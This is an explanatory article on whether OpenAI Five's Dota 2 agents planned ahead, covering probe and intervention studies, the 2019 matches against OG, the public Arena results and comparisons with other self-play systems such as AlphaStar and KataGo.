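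The team also recorded how early a decoder correctly predicted each event. Predictions came earlier for networks with more training, and the team concluded that the agents planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The paper's abstract says "minutes", which overstates this result. The range falls between the time scales given in the StarCraft survey, which are about 30 seconds for tactics and three minutes for strategy.

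About 18 minutes into the first game against the world champions OG in April 2019, the decoders predicted that the agents would attack the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the agents were about to take those towers, and the decoders were also predicting attacks on towers inside the enemy base. The agents attacked those after another 29 seconds.

In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The heroes approached it 27 seconds later, and the decoders also began predicting an attack on a tower on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero arrived to defend that second tower, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

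Berner and colleagues describe a more revealing case from the first game, in which two of the agents' heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, were attacking a tower in the bottom lane. The decoder's predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose, then fell to zero after human players chased them away. The agents' creeps destroyed the tower anyway half a minute later, so the decoder had correctly predicted what these heroes would do rather than what would happen to the tower.

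Each hero has its own memory, so the predictions also give evidence about coordination. For several buildings in that game, the decoders predicted that all five heroes would join the attack, and they did. For a few others, the decoders predicted that one or two heroes would not join, and those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map. The five memories therefore contained compatible information about who would go where, although this is less surprising because the five replicas share their parameters and nearly all their observations.

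All of this evidence comes from 2019. The 56,000 versions are of Rerun, which OpenAI trained between May and July, and the examples come from the agents that beat OG. OpenAI reported that those agents won 99.9% of their games against the version that lost at The International in 2018, though on a game update that favoured the newer agents. Nobody published similar readings for the 2018 network, which had an LSTM half as wide. It may have contained the same kind of information, since Rerun's network did quite early in training, but the decoder results can't confirm this.

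### Forecasts and intentions

A decoder can correctly predict an attack even if the network has no plan. Suppose five healthy heroes stand near the middle tower with a wave of creeps, and three of their opponents are dead. Anyone who knows the game would expect the tower to fall within a minute. The LSTM state has to reflect this situation for the agent to choose its next action, and a decoder can learn what usually follows. These decoders had more than one layer, so they could do some of that inference themselves. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes an earlier warning that complex decoders may infer features that the network doesn't use.

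Several of the team's results are hard to explain if the decoders were reading the agents' intentions. The decoders also predicted the enemy's attacks, which an agent can't intend. They predicted a hero's death, which the hero was trying to avoid and in one example narrowly escaped. They made some correct predictions from version 0, at the start of training, when there were no plans to read. In each case the decoder must have used information about the situation, and it may have predicted the agents' own attacks the same way.

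The early peak also gives some reason to doubt the planning interpretation. Rerun's TrueSkill rose from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000, so the agents became far stronger after the predictions of their own attacks had stopped improving. If the decoders were detecting plans, one might expect better players' plans to be easier to find. But stronger opponents also defend better, which makes any attack harder to predict.

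Other researchers have predicted events in Dota 2 without access to anyone's intentions. In *Time to Die* (2019), Katona, Spick and colleagues trained a network on the recorded state of more than 7,000 professional and semi-professional matches to predict which heroes would die within five seconds. It caught 72.5% of deaths, and 37.7% of the deaths it predicted happened. That is a good result, since deaths made up only about 1% of the data, but precision dropped drastically with windows of up to 20 seconds. Attacks on towers are probably easier to predict than deaths, because towers don't move and heroes have to gather before they attack. Predicting these attacks a minute ahead from the game state alone would therefore be less impressive than predicting deaths that early.

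Training a second decoder on the observations alone would show how much the LSTM state adds, but neither OpenAI paper reports doing this. Even a clear advantage for the LSTM state wouldn't prove that it contains plans. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict an agent's next five moves in the puzzle game Sokoban, with and without access to its internal state. Access helped moderately for an agent that behaves as if it plans, but also for a standard agent that doesn't. They concluded that the internal state might contain plans, or might just describe the situation in a form that is easier to learn from.

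Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the simpler example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A decoder could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning. In their study of language models, a representation of a goal counts as a plan only if it causes the model to reach that goal and also shapes the steps that come before. In Dota 2, a representation of the attack on the middle tower would have to be part of why the hero in the bottom lane stops farming and sets off.

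Prediction results also can't rule out planning. An agent can give up gold now for a tower in three minutes without storing that decision, if its policy favours walking towards the tower at every timestep. The heroes' changing positions then largely take the place of memory, because a hero halfway to the tower is in a different situation from one still farming. Raiman and his co-authors seem to underrate this possibility by treating the LSTM as almost the only source of consistency. Such an agent would be planning ahead in the sense used for the safe-lane trade, even if no decoder could find a plan in its memory.

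### Changing the memory

Researchers can test whether a representation guides behaviour by changing it and watching what the agent does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent trained to play Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Like OpenAI Five, their agent had an LSTM-type memory and learned by reinforcement without an explicit model of the game.

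The researchers first trained linear decoders to predict from the network's internal state whether the agent would later step onto each square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction. These decoders did far better than ones given only the board, a comparison missing for OpenAI Five. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the paths became more accurate, as they would if the agent was still working on its plan.

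The team then altered the network's memory using vectors from linear decoders. Training a decoder produces a vector for each possible answer, such as "the agent will never step here", and adding that vector to the memory for a square pushes the network towards representing that answer. The team built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the longer route when the routes were for walking, and 56% to 81% when they were for a box. Random vectors of similar size worked about 30% of the time for walking routes and 4% to 32% for boxes.

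The board was the same with and without the change, so it can't explain why the agent took a worse route. Even an accurate prediction can't rule out that explanation. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board and has no opponents, so a plan made at the start can remain valid to the end, whereas a plan in Dota 2 may be out of date within seconds.

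Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tested whether a similar Sokoban agent needed its memory of the plan. They set certain parts of the memory to zero and let the network recompute them from the previous observation alone, which erased anything they had stored from before that observation. Erasing the 59 parts they had identified as holding the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of plan-holding parts doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

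In other networks, the same kind of test has found information that a decoder can read but the network hardly uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, a decoder could read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal state at that point with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the other models almost none did, although the decoders worked well on them too.

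A network can also represent a good plan without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the chess network Leela, which represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. In many puzzles, the winning move appeared in the middle layers, but the last layers replaced it with a safer one. When the researchers counteracted this bias toward safer moves, the network chose the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. So a poor decision by OpenAI Five, such as a badly timed trip to Roshan, wouldn't prove that the network had failed to represent a better one.

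Nobody has published a test of this kind on OpenAI Five. Researchers could take a moment when the decoders predict an attack on the middle tower, alter the heroes' memories so that the decoders predict an attack on the bottom tower instead, and continue the game from the same position. If the heroes turned towards the bottom lane, it would be fair to say the memory contains a plan. Following Taufeeque and colleagues, researchers could also erase the information about the attack at every timestep and see whether the heroes still arrived together. Both tests would need many repetitions because the agents choose their actions partly at random. Researchers would have to run the tests on the August 2018 network to learn anything about the agents that lost at The International.

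## Later matches and comparable systems

OpenAI kept training the agents that lost at The International. By April 2019 they had played twelve more games against professional teams and won them all, the last two against OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against them for four days, and a few teams found ways to win.

### Twelve wins in a row

Berner and colleagues list these games:

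| Date | Opponent | Length of each win | Hero selection | Game version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | line-ups from The International twice, then a draft | 7.19 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 24:29, 25:08, 27:36, 25:30 (all surrenders) | line-ups from The International, a draft, two mirror matches | 7.19 twice, then 7.20 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 17:11, 31:33, 28:16 | two drafts, one "reverse" draft | 7.20d |
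| 13 April 2019 | OG | 38:18, 20:51 | drafts | 7.21d |

In April, Irpan and gwern both gave the three private series as 2–0, so OpenAI had apparently announced only some of the games.

The first two games against Lithium are the closest to a rematch of The International. The agents won both six weeks after that event, with the same line-ups and version of the game and a single courier. In August, they had won no game longer than 25 minutes against a strong team. Both Lithium games lasted more than 48 minutes, so the agents could now win long games too. However, Lithium may have been weaker than paiN or the Chinese stars, and the length of the games doesn't show whether the agents ever had to come back from behind.

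OpenAI had changed less in those six weeks than it would by April. The main differences were a network with 3.6 times as many parameters and about 50% more training iterations.

The later results also depend less on the draft, a factor that made the Benchmark hard to interpret. Only six of the twelve wins followed an ordinary draft. Three used the line-ups from The International, two were mirror matches, and one followed a "reverse" draft, in which the two teams probably swapped the heroes they had picked.

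The agents won three of the eight games in August and all twelve of the later games. If their chance of winning was the same for every game within each group, the 95% interval for their win rate is 9% to 76% for the August games and 74% to 100% for the later ones. If the date had made no difference, the chance of all five losses falling among the first eight of the twenty games would be 1 in 277.

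The agents that beat OG still used PPO, an LSTM and self-play, with no hierarchy and no search outside the draft, so the earlier defeats at The International did not mark the limit of the method. Andrey Kurenkov had suggested at the time of those defeats that long-term thinking would need new systems.

### The games against OG

OG had won The International in August 2018, but by April 2019 the site GosuGamers ranked it only 11th in the world. Irpan thought the ranking hardly mattered, because game-playing agents that reached semi-professional level had so far needed little more than extra training to reach professional level.

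According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG built its first line-up around two weaknesses it thought the agents had, early ambushes and randomness. One player took Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, to the middle lane. Another used Viper to kill enemy creeps before they reached the fighting. This worked at first, and OG led by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes, The Register reported. OG's N0tail said afterwards, "I thought we had game one for sure." The agents then killed three of OG's heroes in a row, and the network's estimate of its chance of winning rose to 95%. In the second game the agents were already taking barracks after 17 minutes.

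The network estimated that the draft again favoured the agents, with their chance of winning the first game rising from 52.8% before OG's first pick to 65.1% after it. gwern noted final estimates of about 70% for the first game and 60% for the second. OG normally chose from 117 heroes, and a commenter in gwern's thread pointed out that professionals had little reason to practise with only 17.

gwern was impressed by the result but also a little disappointed. The agents might have improved their early game so much that OG never got to use the slow strategies that had worked at The International. If so, the match couldn't show whether they still fell apart when behind. That is a fair description of the second game in particular.

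Berner and colleagues give some evidence on this point from human players, who told them that as training went on, the agents began to give more of their gold to their strongest heroes, and to avoid fights and farm when they were behind. In August the Chinese team had beaten the agents by concentrating its gold on its strongest heroes, and the agents had struggled to recover from behind. If the players were right, training improved both skills, but Berner and colleagues do not report how often the agents used either tactic.

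An OpenAI engineer who posted as FakePsyho gave another example in the 2019 question session that gwern archived. The team had expected agents to find it extremely hard to learn to move heroes around the map early in the game, because doing so lowers reward at first and the agents have to discover that it raises reward later. It turned out to be fairly easy. This behavior fits the definition of planning ahead, at least for the 2019 agents.

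### How much was due to more training

OpenAI (2019) attributed the win over OG to eight times as much training compute, the one major change since The International. The agents had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, up from about 10,000. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and reverted changes.

The published compute figures don't fit together well. OpenAI gives 35 petaflop/s-days for the Benchmark model, though its original estimate, preserved in a thread by gwern, was 190. Berner and colleagues give about 770 by the OG match, 22 times the 35 figure. If the total grew eightfold between The International and the OG match, it would already have been about 100 at The International, only 17 days after the Benchmark.

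A rough calculation suggests that the eightfold figure for growth in training compute is too low. If compute grows in proportion to the amount of play and the number of parameters, the 35,000 years of play after The International took about 12.5 times as much compute as the first 10,000, because the network was 3.6 times as large. The total would then have grown about 13.5-fold. But OpenAI also varied how often it reused each sample, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

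Besides training the network more and enlarging it, OpenAI added observations such as Roshan's timing, lines of sight and the areas that spells affect. It gave the network control of buyback and let heroes use healing items on team-mates. It also lengthened the horizon, raised team spirit to 1 and moved to two newer versions of the game.

In *The International 2018 Results*, OpenAI had also called for removing the remaining scripts. Most were still in place when the agents beat OG, so the scripts can't have been what kept them from beating professionals earlier.

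OpenAI measured a 99.9% win rate for the final version against the version from The International, using a game update that favoured the newer agents. This result doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch over two months in 2019, with the final network, observations and game rules in place from the start. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 770 for the original run, and won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The final design therefore didn't need as much compute as the original run had used. Much of the original training was done with a smaller network, older rules and settings that OpenAI later abandoned.

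Rerun also gives some idea of how much training alone can improve the agents. A 99.9% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 30 TrueSkill points. The version that beat OG was rated 254, so the version from The International would be at about 224. Rerun passed that level between its 13th and 20th days, after at most about 60 petaflop/s-days of compute. It then overtook the version that beat OG without any change to its network or the rules, although OpenAI did adjust a few training settings. More training with the same design can therefore produce an improvement as large as the one between August and April.

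This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it for the 2018 agents. Rerun had the larger network and better observations throughout, and the smaller network might have levelled off sooner. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train the August design for much longer under the August rules. Rerun also has no published match against a professional team. Its rating comes from games against other bots, which might all share a weakness that people could exploit.

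### The public Arena

After the OG match, an interviewer asked N0tail whether OG could win one of five more games. N0tail said "for sure", and that after 50 games OG would be winning very reliably. Irpan, who reported the exchange, expected someone in the public to find an odd strategy that the agents couldn't handle.

OpenAI tested the agents in an event called OpenAI Five Arena from 18 to 21 April 2019. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against the agents, which won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

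The agents' 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some of them straight after the draft. Without those games, the agents won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4% rate, which includes the abandoned games. The 99.0% rate probably slightly understates the agents' performance, since people mostly abandon games they expect to lose.

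By either figure, the agents could beat almost any team they faced. The first human win came after six hours and 459 games, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in about 45 minutes. By the end, 115 players with an average rating of 6,500 had beaten the agents. For comparison, the semi-professional team of June 2018 was rated 5,500, already in the 99th percentile.

The overall rate is a weaker measure of whether a good team could learn to win consistently, because it mostly reflects teams that never found a method. GamesBeat reports that the teams with at least one win had a combined win rate of 24%, which suggests that they won 42 games and lost about 130. Four teams won two games in a row, and one team won ten in a row. That team had clearly found something that worked, because with a 24% chance of winning each game, the odds against ten straight wins would be more than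 a million to one.

### How people beat the agents

The agents didn't learn from the Arena games because OpenAI had exported a fixed copy of the network. One of its researchers explained that games against people would have had little effect anyway among millions of games between bots. Players shared their findings on Reddit and Discord. Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Wagamama, who wrote: "They are not learning, but we humans are". Greg Brockman told Vice that the winning teams exploited every weakness they could find, built up resources gradually and never fought the agents on even terms.

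ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team with ten wins avoided group fights and split-pushed, attacking in a lane away from the agents. The players also cut the agents' creep waves. Dota 2 buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the five agents couldn't use their strength in fights to break into the base. The human players used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the agents' Ancient, they destroyed it quickly because the agents were slow to defend it.

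The agents had presumably met few opponents like this in training, because their copies preferred to fight as a group and would usually have split up less skilfully than this team. FakePsyho said that because the agents had played only against themselves, they greatly underestimated how well their own best tactic, a push by five heroes, works against people.

The ten wins are better evidence about adaptation than the single game against the Chinese team at The International. The agents' memory lasted through each game, so they could have changed their tactics after seeing their opponents avoid fights and attack other lanes. According to ONE Esports, the team consistently used the same strategy, and the agents never countered it well enough. The agents had trained for 45,000 years by then, so the weaker agents of August 2018 would probably have done no better.

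Scripted item purchases were partly responsible. A team usually counters invisible heroes by buying items that reveal them, but the agents didn't control their own purchases. Brockman called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't fix, but thought the agents could still learn to deal with invisibility. FakePsyho said OpenAI had seen promising results from letting the network choose its items, but had run out of time to use this against OG or in the Arena.

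Creeps had been a weakness since 2017, when players beat the one-against-one bot by luring creeps. The method in the Arena was different and much harder to carry out, and even a strong team needed several skills at once and a lot of patience. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots, and the results support this.

The agents also continued to have trouble with Fissure, an ability of the hero Earthshaker. Berner and colleagues found that the network rated Earthshaker lower than people do. They explain that the agents struggled with Fissure's geometry, which made the hero weaker than others in training games. The drafting program could therefore rate Earthshaker as a poor pick even for a human team that used Fissure well. Riki posed a similar problem, since people and the agents played that hero very differently.

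Other mistakes did less harm. Vice reported that the agents never tried to destroy their own dying towers, which would have reduced the enemy's reward. FakePsyho said that placing wards and choosing which of a lane's two barracks to attack first had been unexpectedly hard to learn, but that a bug or a poor design choice might be responsible.

### The charge of brittleness

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses the Arena to argue that OpenAI Five was "very brittle". After 45,000 years of play, it could beat the best players, but within days non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it. It also couldn't play the full game, because it had been trained on only a small fraction of the heroes.

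Chollet argues more broadly that skill at one task is little evidence of intelligence if a system can have unlimited training data. He gives the example of a program that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough data, the program could play any video game well, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike the ones it had stored. Chollet thinks current deep-learning systems, including OpenAI Five, are conceptually similar.

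Chollet is right that people found a reliable strategy within days, but only one of the 3,193 teams won reliably, or perhaps three or four on a generous reading. Most of the teams that won did so only occasionally. A system can also be brittle in Chollet's sense and still plan ahead, since a habit learned in training can count as planning. His criticism applies more directly to adaptation, where the agents have to respond to plans that rarely came up in training.

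The Arena's cooperative mode is some evidence against the comparison with a table. The agents had trained only with copies of themselves as team-mates, but they could also play alongside people. OpenAI had assumed before The International that this would take dedicated training, and was surprised by how well it worked. The commentator Sheever said that an agent playing Viper had sacrificed itself to save her hero. Since the agents could work with human team-mates, their teamwork didn't depend entirely on every hero running the same network. But this evidence is mostly players' impressions, and an agent can be a useful team-mate just by fighting well.

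### Other systems trained by self-play

OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played *StarCraft II*, both beat good professionals in private and then lost their first live matches against professionals, according to OpenAI. The two projects ran at the same time, and Berner and colleagues note that both systems read the game as structured data, carried information forward in an LSTM and were trained partly with reinforcement learning.

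OpenAI Five and AlphaStar differed most in their training opponents. OpenAI Five played against current and past versions of one network, while AlphaStar trained in a league of several agents, some of which learned specifically to beat certain others. An agent in such a league can benefit from a strategy that works against only one opponent, so it may find weaknesses that ordinary self-play misses. AlphaStar also used statistics from human games to vary its strategies during training. Either method might have exposed OpenAI Five to more split-pushing, but OpenAI didn't test either in Dota 2.

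In 2020, Tencent reported agents for *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game of the same type as Dota 2, that could play 40 heroes and beat top players. The company first trained separate networks on small groups of heroes, then trained a single network to imitate them all, and continued training that network through self-play. This suggests that such agents don't have to be limited to a small hero pool, but *Honor of Kings* is a shorter game, so the same approach might not have worked for OpenAI.

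In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers showed that strong Go programs trained by self-play also had serious flaws. A commenter in gwern's thread on the OG match had written that people had been unable to find flaws in AlphaGo, probably because it searched through future moves, and wondered whether Dota 2 would be different. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent was poor at ordinary Go but won by playing moves that led KataGo to blunder. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the weakness persisted even after KataGo had trained against the attack.

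Like OpenAI Five, KataGo learned mainly by self-play and could beat nearly everyone, yet lost repeatedly to an opponent with an unusual strategy. KataGo certainly plans, because it searches many moves ahead before it plays. Repeated losses to one odd strategy therefore don't show that a system can't plan, and that includes OpenAI Five's ten defeats in the Arena.
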